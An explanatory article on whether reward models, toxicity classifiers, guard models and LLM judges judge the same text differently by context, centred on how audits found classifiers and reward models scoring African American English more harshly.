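# Do reward models and safety classifiers judge the same text differently in different community contexts?

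## Learned judges and what counts as reading the same text differently

A learned judge is a model trained to score a piece of text or give a verdict on it. Such models influence which answers a chatbot learns to give, which comments a newspaper's website holds back, and which AI systems pass a safety test. Developers and platforms rely on them because people cannot read everything. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perspective API, for years the standard tool for scoring abusive language, handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. The same teasing sentence can be affectionate in one setting and insulting in another. Testing whether learned judges' verdicts also change with the setting, and whether they change for good reasons, requires defining what "the same text" means and what counts as a change.

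### Four kinds of judge

A **reward model** takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a number that estimates how much people would prefer that answer. Developers usually start from an existing language model, add an output layer that produces the number, and train the result on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) lists three main uses: filtering training data, picking the best of several candidate answers, and providing the scores that a chatbot learns to raise during reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of its training.

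In the notation of Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, training minimises the following loss:

loss = −log σ(S(chosen) − S(rejected))

Here S is the model's score for a text, and σ is the sigmoid function, σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. We can read σ of the score gap as the model's probability that the chosen answer beats the rejected one. When the two scores are equal, that probability is one half and the loss is about 0.69. If the chosen answer leads by 2 points, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it trails by 2 points, the loss is 2.13. Training therefore raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's, most strongly for pairs the model ranks wrongly.

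This formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so a reward of 3.2 means nothing on its own. A half-point drop may be large for one reward model and trivial for another. The two answers in a pair share a prompt, so the loss never compares scores across prompts. If an experimenter adds a label to the prompt and one answer's score rises, that is weaker evidence of a different judgment than a change in which of two answers scores higher. The formula also leaves out why the raters preferred an answer. If the preferred answers tend to share a dialect or tone, a model can lower its loss by rewarding that dialect or tone.

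A **toxicity classifier** takes in a text and returns a number between 0 and 1, higher for text that is more likely to be toxic, hateful or abusive. The best-known example is Perspective API, from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw, which counts a comment as toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that it would probably drive others out of the conversation. Publishers use the scores to moderate comments. Of the 241 papers that Hartmann and colleagues surveyed, 29 used the scores to remove toxic text from training data and 61 used them to grade what language models write. Users typically turn the score into a verdict by choosing a cut-off, often without reporting it. With a cut-off of 0.5, for example, a move from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the verdict, while a move from 0.10 to 0.40 does not. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as Perspective's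 last day of service.

A **guard model** is a language model fine-tuned to label prompts or replies as safe or unsafe according to a list of harms. Developers can use one guard model to screen users' prompts to a chatbot and another to screen the chatbot's replies. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic language models, describes this arrangement.

A guard model typically receives a list of unsafe categories, the conversation, and a request to assess only the last message, as in the prompt template printed in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025). It outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, for unsafe messages, the categories they violate. Some guard models accept categories that the user defines, according to *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark that covers 18 of them. Others have a middle label, such as "controversial" in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which applies to replies that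 contain nothing overtly harmful but might cause harm or offence in another setting or to other readers.

An **LLM judge** is a general-purpose large language model prompted to grade, compare or classify texts. The prompt's author chooses what the input includes and what the output should be, usually a grade, a winner or a label. People use LLM judges to rank models on public leaderboards and to train reward models, as Yagubyan (2026) notes in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, and large-scale safety testing depends heavily on them.

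A judge's surrounding context is everything it receives besides the text it is judging, such as a source label, a community's name, an earlier conversation, a document or a policy. The four kinds of judge differ considerably in how much context they can take in. An LLM judge can take in almost anything, whereas Perspective takes in only a short text, so it gives a comment the same score wherever someone posts it.

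### Identical strings and matched meanings

Discussions of inconsistent judges often run together three rather different experimental situations.

Suppose an LLM judge grades the prose of the same essay twice, once with a note that a student wrote it and once with a note that a chatbot did. Since only the source label differs, any change in the grade comes from either the label or chance.

A dialect pair, by contrast, consists of two different strings with the same meaning. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) pairs the question "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" with "What my partner iPhone PIN?", a version in African American English (AAE), a variety that toxicity classifiers have tended to flag more often. The two versions count as "the same text" only if the translation preserved the meaning, and a changed verdict can be attributed to dialect only if nothing else changed.

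That second condition is hard to meet because judges also react to odd spelling itself. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) added typos, informal spelling and broken punctuation to 3,822 passages and asked four LLM judges which of two people, if either, each passage supported. At a realistic level of noise, between 0.7% and 12.3% of verdicts changed, depending on the judge and the type of noise. One type combined informal spelling with sentence endings from Singaporean, Indian and West African English. Another combined much the same spelling with internet fillers such as "lol". For the least stable judge, 12.0% of verdicts changed with the regional endings and 10.6% with the internet fillers, so most of the effect probably had little to do with the regional markers.

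Finally, "you absolute idiot" has a different effect when sent to an old friend who has locked himself out again than when sent to a stranger asking for help, even though the text is identical. A toxicity judge that returns the same verdict for both has arguably missed that difference, and Perspective cannot return different verdicts.

In both the labelled essay and the insult, the text stays identical while its surroundings change, whereas a dialect pair is identical in meaning at best. The essay and the insult differ in whether the surroundings are relevant to the question, and the experimenter has to decide that before interpreting the data.

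### Warranted and unwarranted shifts

A shift in judgment is warranted if the context changes the text's meaning, its effect or the rule that applies to it, and unwarranted if the context is irrelevant to the question the judge was meant to answer.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, formalize the second half of this. They divide the features of a case into those relevant and those irrelevant to the decision, and require that f(x) = f(O(x)), where f is the judge, x is the case and O is any operation that alters only irrelevant features. For example, replacing "James Smith" with "Jamal Washington" on a résumé should not change the hiring recommendation.

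A changed verdict alone doesn't show whether a judge has made a mistake, because that depends on its task. For example, a judge might see the same mocking comment twice, labeled first as coming from a boxing forum that allows trash talk and then as coming from a bereavement forum that bans it. Its verdict should stay the same if it is grading the quality of the prose, but should change if it is enforcing each forum's rules. Basu and Chakraborty's classification is also open to argument. They treat the source of a study, such as Harvard Medical School or a community college, as irrelevant when the stated evidence is the same, but one could reply that the source is at least weak evidence of how carefully the work was done.

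Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, split a safety verdict into two steps. The judge first works out what kind of content a prompt contains and how severe it is, then applies a policy to that reading. An explanation of new slang can properly change the reading, and a new policy can properly change the verdict even if the reading stays the same. The paper counts flips in both cases, and also checks accuracy against human labels because a judge can flip in the wrong direction.

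A guard model needs to see the prompt to judge a reply, because "yes, two spoonfuls" may be harmless or deadly depending on the question. But *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) found that a harmful prompt made one guard model, Llama Guard 3 8B, more likely to label the reply harmful whether or not it was. Much of this shift looks unwarranted, since the harm in that benchmark's replies was usually evident from the replies alone.

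Stable verdicts alone do not make a judge good. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a test on 493 pairs of replies, with one reply in each pair written to satisfy a grading criterion and the other to violate it. The verdict changed as it should have in 37.7% of pairs, stayed the same in 39.6% and changed in the wrong direction in 17.8%. This test varied the reply rather than its context, but a judge this unresponsive to content could look stable in a test of irrelevant labels.

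### Measuring a shift

The usual method is a paired design, in which the same judge evaluates every text under both conditions. Comparing the two verdicts on each text removes the large differences between texts. The flip rate is the share of texts whose verdict changes in either direction. The net shift is the change in the average verdict, so opposite flips cancel. A repeat run with nothing changed gives the noise baseline, because many judges return different verdicts on identical input.

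Consider an invented example with 1,000 texts:

| Comparison | Flips to harmful | Flips to harmless | Flip rate | Net shift towards harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label added | 80 | 20 | 10% | 6 points |
| Repeat run, no label | 20 | 20 | 4% | 0 points |

The 10% flip rate measures how many verdicts changed but not in which direction, and without the repeat run one could not tell how many would have changed anyway. Subtracting the repeat run's flip rate leaves 6 points. The simplest explanation is that about 20 verdicts flipped each way by chance and the label moved another 60 to harmful. This subtraction is rough because a label that moves a borderline text well past the threshold also stops its verdict from varying between runs, so the label may have affected more than 60 texts. The experimenter would have to run each condition several times to identify which texts it affected.

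The net shift does show a direction, and chance is unlikely to explain it. If flips were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as lopsided as 80 to 20 would occur about once in a billion tries. But flips in opposite directions cancel out in the net shift. Had the label turned 50 verdicts each way, the net shift would have been zero and the flip rate still 10%, well above the baseline. That could happen if a label hurt one group of writers and helped another. The effect of a 6-point rise also depends on the starting share of harmful verdicts. Going from 10% to 16% would enlarge a moderator's queue by more than half, compared with 12% for a rise from 50% to 56%.

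None of these figures shows whether the new verdicts are better or worse than the old ones. Ryu and colleagues state that their flip rate measures stability, not correctness. To tell whether the verdicts improved, an experimenter needs correct answers for each condition, or at least a strong argument that the context is irrelevant.

Real noise baselines vary too widely to borrow one safely from another study. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, sent identical inputs ten times to four LLM judges, with the model version fixed and the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, at zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped on 0.13% of verdicts on one benchmark, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 flipped on 5% to 10%. A label that flipped 3% of verdicts would therefore stand out clearly from the noise in Haiku but not in Sonnet. Gemini 2.5 Pro resembled the repeat run in the invented example. On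 that benchmark, 4.9% of its verdicts flipped, yet no candidate model's overall win or loss against the reference model changed. Its flips were concentrated in close calls, where a small effect of context would presumably also change the verdict.

Definitions of the flip rate also vary. Ayyagari counts the share of pairs of runs that disagree, while Yagubyan counts the share of runs that depart from the majority verdict. If a judge picks one answer 40 times out of 50 and the other 10 times, the flip rate is 33% by the first definition and 20% by the second. Yagubyan's trials also used a higher temperature and randomised the order of the two answers, so some of the 13.6% average flip rate may reflect answer order rather than chance.

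Some experimenters measure noise with trivial edits instead of exact repeats. Basu and Chakraborty changed punctuation or a single synonym in 300 control pairs and got a baseline flip rate of about 5%. Their average flip rate for changes of credential was 5.8%, which is barely distinguishable from that baseline, but the 22.6% they found in financial decisions is well above it. Their average for changes of name and other demographic details was only 2.2%, which suggests that the control pairs overstate the noise for those cases.

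The repeat run also has to use the same version of the judge. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without version numbers, and when researchers rescored a standard set of prompts, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, according to Hartmann and colleagues. An experimenter who compared new scores for labelled text with old scores for unlabelled text would have wrongly attributed those changes to the label.

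A judge with a low baseline can still be biased, because a bias that operates on every run produces no noise. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, that agreed with themselves almost perfectly on repeated runs but still strongly favored answers based on their position.

Reward models return scores on arbitrary scales, so flips and points do not carry over directly. Mire and colleagues instead report Cohen's d, a standardised difference, which in its paired form is the average change in score divided by the standard deviation of the changes. If a set of answers loses half a point on average when translated into AAE, and the individual changes have a standard deviation of one point, d is 0.5 in size, and its sign gives the direction. This makes reward models with different scales comparable, but d depends on how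 consistent a change is as well as how big it is. If a reward model lowered the score of every AAE answer by almost exactly a hundredth of a point, d would be enormous, even though so small a change would rarely affect which of two answers scores higher.

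## African American English and toxicity classifiers

African American English is common among African Americans, though many do not use it and some people of other backgrounds do. It has its own grammar. "He be working out" means he works out regularly, and "they walking too fast" omits a verb that standard American English requires. "Ass" can serve as something close to a pronoun, so "I saw his ass yesterday" means roughly "I saw him yesterday". Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) reported in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* that Perspective API gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%.

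### The 2019 audits

To find out where such scores might come from, the team examined two collections of tweets that researchers often used to train hate speech classifiers. The Davidson dataset, from 2017, contains 24,783 tweets found by searching Twitter for terms from an online lexicon of hate speech. Crowdworkers labelled each tweet as hate speech, offensive or neither. The Founta dataset, from 2018, has about 100,000 tweets, which crowdworkers labelled as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these.

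Neither dataset recorded dialect, so Sap and colleagues estimated it with a detector that Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues had built in 2016. The detector learned which words are typical of each population from some 60 million tweets whose locations were matched to census figures on race. It gives each tweet a probability of being in AAE and another of being in "white-aligned" English. The AAE probability correlated at 0.42 with the "offensive" label in the Davidson dataset and at 0.35 with "abusive" in the Founta dataset. Its correlation with the Davidson dataset's "hate speech" label was slightly negative, so the crowdworkers there seem to have taken AAE for crude language rather than hatred.

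The team then trained a neural classifier on each dataset and tested it on held-out tweets. The Davidson classifier labelled 46.3% of non-offensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% of non-offensive white-aligned tweets. For the Founta classifier, the rates of false "abusive" labels were 26.0% for AAE tweets and 4.5% for white-aligned tweets. The Founta classifier also failed to flag 30.5% of the white-aligned tweets that annotators had marked as abusive, hateful or spam, compared with only 4.2% of such AAE tweets.

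The Davidson classifier was more accurate overall on AAE tweets (94.3%) than on white-aligned ones (87.5%), even though it misclassified nearly half of the non-offensive AAE tweets. Since its total error on AAE tweets was 5.7%, at most about one in eight AAE tweets in the test set can have been non-offensive. A classifier trained on similar data can achieve high accuracy by treating AAE as a sign of offence.

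Sap and colleagues also ran the classifiers on tweets from outside the two datasets. In a corpus of 56 million tweets, the average predicted probability that a tweet was "offensive" was 38.7% for AAE and 18.5% for white-aligned English. This result is the source of the often-repeated claim that classifiers flag AAE up to twice as often. In a separate corpus of tweets by survey participants who had stated their own race, the averages were 20.0% for the 374 African American participants and 13.5% for the 3,184 white participants. The gap is smaller, presumably because many of the African American participants were writing standard English, but it does not depend on the dialect detector because race was self-reported.

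Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, ran a similar audit on five Twitter datasets, including the one Davidson had helped to create. They trained a simple classifier on each dataset and applied all five to 1.1 million tweets in AAE and 14.5 million in white-aligned English. The tweets came from people whose language the Blodgett detector placed, on average, at least 80% in one of these two groups. The table gives the share of each group's tweets that the classifiers put in the main negative classes.

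| Training dataset | Predicted class | AAE | White-aligned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Davidson | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Davidson | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| Golbeck | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Founta | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |
| Founta | Hate speech | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |

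The Waseem and Hovy classifier's racism class was the only one clearly predicted more often for white-aligned tweets than for AAE tweets, and both rates were very low (0.3% and 0.1%).

### What annotators knew about the author

A classifier learns from its labels, and the people who wrote those labels had usually seen nothing but the tweet. Sap and colleagues therefore tested whether the labels would change if annotators knew more. They took 1,351 tweets, balanced across dialects, toxicity labels and the two datasets, and collected five annotations of each tweet in each of three conditions. The 110 control workers saw the tweet alone. Another 143 workers also saw the dialect that the detector had assigned. A further 81 read that the author was, for example, "likely Black/African American", an inference from the same detector. All of them answered whether the tweet was offensive to them and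 whether it could be offensive to anyone. These are the answers for the AAE tweets:

| Question | Information given | Yes | Maybe | No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive to anyone? | None | 42.5% | 25.1% | 32.3% |
| Offensive to anyone? | Dialect | 33.1% | 22.7% | 44.1% |
| Offensive to anyone? | Likely race | 30.1% | 28.4% | 41.4% |
| Offensive to you? | None | 26.9% | 12.5% | 60.6% |
| Offensive to you? | Dialect | 23.2% | 12.8% | 64.0% |
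| Offensive to you? | Likely race | 18.0% | 15.0% | 67.0% |

To test these differences, the team scored "yes" as 1, "maybe" as 0.5 and "no" as 0. The mean score for "offensive to anyone" fell from 0.55 to 0.44 when workers knew either the dialect or the likely race. The mean for "offensive to you" fell from 0.33 to 0.25 when they knew the likely race, but the smaller drop with dialect alone was not statistically significant.

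In this experiment, people judged the same tweets differently when told that they were in AAE. Much of the change looks warranted, because knowing that a tweet is in AAE helps a reader understand what "his ass" means in it. However, the paper has no independent record of which tweets were insulting, so some workers may also have judged real insults more leniently.

Workers in both informed conditions also read in their instructions that certain words, including the suffix "-ass", are considered harmless in AAE or when Black people use them. Part of the drop may come from those instructions rather than from the label on each tweet. Sap and colleagues also worry that some workers may have answered so as not to seem prejudiced. About three quarters of the workers were white. Nobody trained a classifier on the new labels, so we don't know how much of the gap between dialects they would have closed.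 The experiment does show that the original labels depended on what information the annotators had.

### From labels to learned associations

If annotators misjudge AAE, prejudice is an obvious possible cause. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Annotators with Attitudes*. They gave 641 Americans a scale of racist beliefs and other questionnaires, then asked them to rate 15 posts. Five posts were in AAE without swearing, five were anti-Black and five were only vulgar.

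Annotators' attitudes were only weakly associated with their ratings of the AAE posts. People with higher racist-belief scores rated these posts as slightly more racist, but the correlation was 0.089, less than 1% of the variation in ratings. No attitude predicted how offensive people found the posts, and white and Black annotators did not differ significantly. Racist beliefs were much more strongly associated with whether people recognised racism in the anti-Black posts. People with higher scores rated those posts as less racist, with a correlation of −0.57.

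In a second study, 173 annotators rated 571 posts, and this time the AAE posts could contain swearing and slurs. Conservative annotators rated these posts as more offensive and more racist, and the association was strongest for posts containing the form of the n-word that ends in "-a", which many African Americans use without hostility. The two studies suggest that annotators' beliefs affect ratings mostly through reactions to particular words. They also give little reason to think that choosing annotators by race or politics would solve the problem. Feminist and anti-racism activists annotated one of the datasets in the 2019 audits, and the classifier trained on it still labelled AAE tweets as sexist about twice as often as white-aligned ones.

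The step from labels to classifier is easiest to follow in the logistic regression that Davidson and colleagues used. In simplified form, the model computes

log-odds of "offensive" = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

where each x records whether a word or short phrase occurs in the tweet, each w is a learned weight and b is a constant. Words that occur mostly in tweets with the "offensive" label get positive weights. Suppose a tweet would otherwise have a 5% probability of being offensive, which is a log-odds of about −2.9. If it contains one word with a weight of 3, the probability rises to about 51%. The weight is the same whoever is writing and whatever the word is doing in the sentence. Neural classifiers can take word order into account, but they too learn whatever regularities the labels contain. Sap and colleagues fitted a word-weight model of this kind to the Founta data and found that the two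 words with the most weight towards "hateful" were the singular and plural of that same reclaimed form.

Such weights can also arise from how tweets are collected, even if every label is correct. Davidson and colleagues point out that AAE is over-represented in the 2017 dataset because some of the search terms were especially common among its speakers on Twitter. A search for swear words and slurs returns the AAE tweets that contain them and leaves out the ordinary ones, so most of the AAE in the dataset would be labelled "offensive" even if annotators made no mistakes. Neither telling annotators the dialect nor adding more AAE from the same searches would fix this, though people often blame this kind of bias on a shortage of data. Adding harmless AAE would be a better remedy.

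### Swearing, grammar and inferred dialect

Both audits are open to a serious objection because nobody knew how many of the tweets outside the labelled datasets were abusive. Sap and colleagues assumed that the average tweet is equally toxic across dialects. If the AAE tweets contained more abuse, or more of the words people use in abuse, the higher flag rates would not show that the classifiers react to dialect. The dialect detector adds to the difficulty because it identifies AAE partly by vocabulary, which Davidson and colleagues concede may overlap with the words the classifiers associate with abuse.

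They tried to control for this by comparing only tweets that contained the same word. The "-a" form of the n-word appears in about 2.25% of the AAE tweets and 0.15% of the white-aligned ones. Among tweets containing it, the gaps mostly shrank and some reversed. The classifier trained on the Davidson data flagged nearly all of these tweets in both groups, labelling 57.8% of the AAE tweets and 64.5% of the white-aligned ones as hate speech and most of the rest as offensive. With "bitch" as the shared word, most gaps were small, but the Founta classifier labelled 7.4% of the AAE tweets as hate speech, compared with 2.7% of the white-aligned ones.

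Those two words cannot explain the overall difference. Without any matching, the Davidson classifier put 22.2% of AAE tweets and 8.4% of white-aligned tweets in one of its two negative classes, a gap of 13.8 points. "Bitch" appears in 1.7% of the AAE tweets and 0.5% of the others. Even if the classifier flagged every tweet containing either word, the difference in their frequency would account for only about 3.3 points, or a quarter of the gap. Similarly, when Sap and colleagues removed the tweets containing each word in turn, almost all of the correlations between AAE and the toxicity labels remained.

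Swear words in general could still have an effect that two words alone cannot. In *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022) took about 6,000 AAE tweets with swear words and replaced each swear word with a milder word of similar meaning, such as "her butt" for "her ass". They ran both versions through two classifiers built on BERT, a widely used language model. One classifier was trained on the Davidson data and the other on the Founta data.

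| Share of AAE tweets flagged | Davidson classifier | Founta classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets with swear words, original | 98.6% | 95.7% |
| The same tweets, reworded | 66.0% | 56.5% |
| All 50,000 AAE tweets in the sample | 29.4% | 25.3% |

Here "flagged" means labelled hateful, offensive or abusive. Swear words clearly cause many of the flags. Bose, Pandey and Fund, in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, repeated this part of the work and broadly confirmed the result, though the size of the effect depended on how they replaced the words.

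The middle row is harder to interpret, because the classifiers still flagged these tweets about twice as often after rewording as they flagged AAE tweets in general. Some replacements had failed. Harris and colleagues checked 50 tweets by hand and found that only 78% had lost all their swear words and kept their meaning. But if that share holds for the whole set, the Davidson classifier flagged at least 56% of the successfully reworded tweets. Perhaps people swear more when they are complaining about someone, and the complaint is still there after the swear words are replaced.

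Harris and colleagues also looked at grammar. They listed words and phrases typical of four kinds of AAE construction, such as "he be" and "don't never", and compared the tweets containing them with the full sample. The Davidson classifier labeled between 25% and 29% of the tweets of each kind "offensive", compared with 28.5% of the full sample. These similar rates are weaker evidence that grammar hardly matters than is often assumed, because the full sample was in AAE too. The comparison was therefore between AAE tweets with a listed phrase and AAE tweets that probably had other features of the dialect. The list also included "gonna" and "wanna", which are common in most kinds of informal English. Harris and colleagues list a direct comparison with standard grammar as future work.

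Profanity rates explain a good deal of the gap in how often classifiers flag AAE, but they don't make it fair. If AAE speakers used the same swear words with the same force as everyone else, only more often, a higher flag rate would follow from the classifier's ordinary rule about rude language. But where the words have a different force, controlling for them removes part of the effect under study. For example, "I saw his ass yesterday" gets a high score because it contains a swear word, and scoring it that way misreads the dialect. The explanation also can't be that classifiers flag all swearing. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) cites an earlier test in which four classifiers handled harmless profanity, such as "That's a great fucking idea", almost perfectly but got most harmless uses of reclaimed slurs wrong.

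### Evidence since 2025

Much of the evidence above comes from classifiers that developers have since replaced. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) ran 10,000 AAE tweets and 10,000 standard English tweets through toxic-bert, an open classifier trained on comments that Jigsaw had released for a public competition. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for AAE and 0.15 for standard English, a ratio Ghimire reports as 1.8. The study adds little to the 2019 audits because it covers one older model, the tweets in the two groups were about different things, and the false positive rates assume that all 20,000 tweets were harmless. The median AAE tweet scored only about 0.05, so a minority with very high scores must have pulled up the average. Either a small set of trigger words or some real abuse would produce that pattern.

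Emotion classifiers show a related bias. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) tested them on labelled texts and found that the best-performing models wrongly detected anger and disgust more often, and joy less often, in texts with many AAE features. One weaker model, SpanEmo, had a false positive rate of 25% on texts with few such features and 60% on texts with many. Because a text can be angry without being toxic, this is only indirect evidence of bias in toxicity classifiers.

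Recent evidence on guard models and LLM judges is limited. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open moderation systems, including two current guard models, on pairs of harmful and harmless messages in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system separated the two less well than an individual native speaker did, but the test did not cover dialects of English. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, audited four moderation systems and four general language models on slurs, and all eight did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. Neither study compared scores for the same message in AAE and in standard English. That comparison would need toxic messages as well as harmless ones. A judge that flags harmless AAE more often might flag all AAE more readily, or it might be worse at telling insults from banter in AAE, and harmless messages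 alone cannot show which.

Tests that name a group may also miss a bias against its dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes earlier work by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues in which language models expressed comparatively positive stereotypes about African Americans when the text stated their race, but judged them negatively when only the dialect implied it. Those judgments were about speakers rather than the toxicity of text. Still, an LLM judge could pass an audit that swaps "a Black user" for "a white user" and still mark down AAE.

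Perspective API is in its last month. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access and for higher quotas in February 2026 and is offering no help with migration. Hartmann and colleagues have saved its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 public datasets, so researchers will still be able to measure how it treated AAE in those texts, but they won't be able to test it on new pairs of sentences. They also can't determine the cause of the bias from the archive, because Jigsaw never documented who Perspective's annotators were or what instructions they followed. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release its annotation guidelines and past versions of the model.

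## Dialect in reward models

A toxicity classifier affects AAE speakers directly when it flags their posts, while a reward model affects them through a chatbot's answers. A biased reward model might pick the worse of two answers more often when the conversation is in AAE, score an answer lower for being in AAE, or favour standard English replies to people who write in AAE. Mire and colleagues tested 17 popular reward models for all three biases.

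Twelve of these models output a score directly. The other five are chatbots that learned through direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that uses preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. One can still derive a score from such a chatbot:

score = log [π(answer | prompt) / π_ref(answer | prompt)]

Here π is the probability the chatbot assigns to the answer, and π_ref is the probability it assigned before this training. The score is positive if the training made the answer more likely.

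### Converting a benchmark into AAE

Measuring accuracy requires prompts that each have a better and a worse answer. Mire and colleagues had no such collection in AAE, so they converted RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, to AAE. Human annotators chose the preferred answer for some items. For others, the preferred answer was the one from the stronger of two language models. The team left out items containing code, which conversion could break, and kept 1,843.

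The team used two sets of ten rules to convert the prompts and both answers. The first set, VALUE, changes grammar, for example by dropping "is" and possessive endings and by turning "any information" into "no information" after a negative. The second, PhonATe, then respells words to suggest an AAE pronunciation, such as "respeck" for "respect".

Three AAE speakers had already judged VALUE's changes in more than 2,500 sentence pairs and found every rule at least 91.4% accurate. Linguistics students who speak AAE had also rated social media posts converted by PhonATe, giving them 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural.

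These checks are less reassuring for long answers, where errors add up. If each change has a 91.4% chance of being right and errors are independent, an answer with ten changes has about a 41% chance of having no errors. The converted answers include "pussen" for "person", "infermation" for "information" and "healthy wase to manned" for "healthy ways to manage".

### Lower accuracy and lower scores

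A reward model gets an item right if it scores the preferred answer above the rejected one. All 17 models were less accurate on the converted items. Average accuracy fell by 4 points, from about 78% to 74%, and individual models dropped by 1 to 7 points. The drop was statistically significant for 12 models. On 1,843 items, 4 points is a net loss of about 74 correct choices. Considerably more choices may have changed, because some wrong ones could have become right.

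One item whose ranking reversed is a request for a partner's iPhone PIN. The preferred answer is a polite refusal several sentences long, and the rejected answer is just "1234". One of the DPO chatbots scored the refusal higher in standard English. After conversion, the refusal included the words "should only be known to deh owner of deh device", while "1234" stayed the same because it had no words for the rules to change. The chatbot then scored "1234" higher.

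Mire and colleagues describe this as the model leaking private information, though a reward model only scores answers that others have written. The bigger problem is that conversion altered one answer heavily and left the other unchanged. A model that gives lower scores to unusual spelling could have reversed its preference in the same way without any bias against AAE. The paper prints eight reversed items, and in four of them the rejected answer is so short that conversion changed at most one word. In another of these four, the correct answer to "Divide 45 by 9" became "Deh result of 45 divided ba 9 5", while the wrong answer stayed "22.5". The eight items are illustrations rather than a random sample, so they don't show how many of the reversals happened this way.

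The second test compared scores for the same answer in the two dialects. Every model scored the converted answers lower on average, with a standardised difference (Cohen's d) between 0.44 and 1.03. If the changes in score are roughly normally distributed, the standard English version would score higher in about 67% of pairs for the least affected model and 85% for the most affected.

The third test held the prompt fixed and varied the dialect of the answer. All 17 models favoured standard English answers, with d between 0.34 and 0.85 for AAE prompts and between 0.39 and 0.96 for standard English prompts. The averages were 0.57 and 0.62, so the advantage of a standard English answer was less than a tenth smaller when the prompt was in AAE. Mire and colleagues conclude that reward models steer conversations towards standard English. This may not be a separate bias, since a model that lowers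 the score of converted text in general will also lower it after an AAE prompt.

### Dialect or strange spelling

The team repeated the comparison on 2,365 human-written pairs, and the pattern largely disappeared. Most pairs matched an AAE tweet with a human translation into standard English, and the rest came from online sources and transcribed speech. Of the 17 models, six scored the standard English versions significantly higher, nine scored the AAE versions significantly higher, and two showed no significant difference. The absolute value of d was below 0.2 for ten models.

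The three strongest preferences for AAE all came from DPO chatbots, so the way their scores were derived may have contributed. Of the twelve models that output a score directly, five favoured AAE, five favoured the other dialect, and two favoured neither.

Mire and colleagues also correlated each text's score with its probability of being AAE, as estimated by the detector from the 2019 toxicity audits. On the human-written texts, the correlation was negative for nine models, meaning that texts more like AAE tended to get lower scores, and positive for eight. For some models, the two tests pointed in opposite directions. InternLM2-20B-Reward slightly favoured the AAE version within pairs, yet its scores fell as texts became more like AAE. The paired comparison is better evidence because it holds the meaning fixed, whereas the correlation also reflects differences in subject matter.

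According to the detector, conversion raised the average AAE probability of RewardBench's preferred answers only from 0.06 to 0.10, while the human-written AAE texts averaged 0.39 and their standard English versions 0.19. The reward models' scores therefore fell most for the texts that moved least towards AAE. The detector was trained on tweets and may miss AAE in formal prose, but this pattern suggests that something other than AAE caused much of the drop.

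Unusual spelling is an obvious possible explanation. Raters probably seldom prefer misspelled answers, so a reward model could learn to score them lower. Mire and colleagues could have tested this with a control version containing just as many misspellings, none of them associated with AAE, but they did not include one.

However, AAE tweets also contain plenty of non-standard spelling, and several models scored them above their standard English versions. Perhaps reward models give lower scores to spellings that almost nobody uses, such as "pussen", but not to ones that are common online, such as "gonna". Familiarity seems to matter in other settings. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that reward models favour the writing styles of particular families of AI models, and that those families dominate widely used open preference data.

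The human-written pairs have a different weakness. Reward models learn to score answers to prompts, but these texts did not answer a prompt, so the team scored them with an empty one. A tweet is an unusual response to an empty prompt in either dialect, so the mixed results may mean that the scores were unreliable rather than that the models were fair. Mire and colleagues give more weight to the converted set because it pairs prompts with answers, and they recommend collecting prompts and answers written in AAE by its speakers.

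It isn't clear whether rule-based conversion understates or overstates the effects of real AAE. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) cites earlier work that found it understates them, but in this experiment the converted text produced much larger effects than real AAE did. Both findings could be right, because rules miss much of the vocabulary and phrasing that AAE speakers use and also introduce mistakes that speakers would never make.

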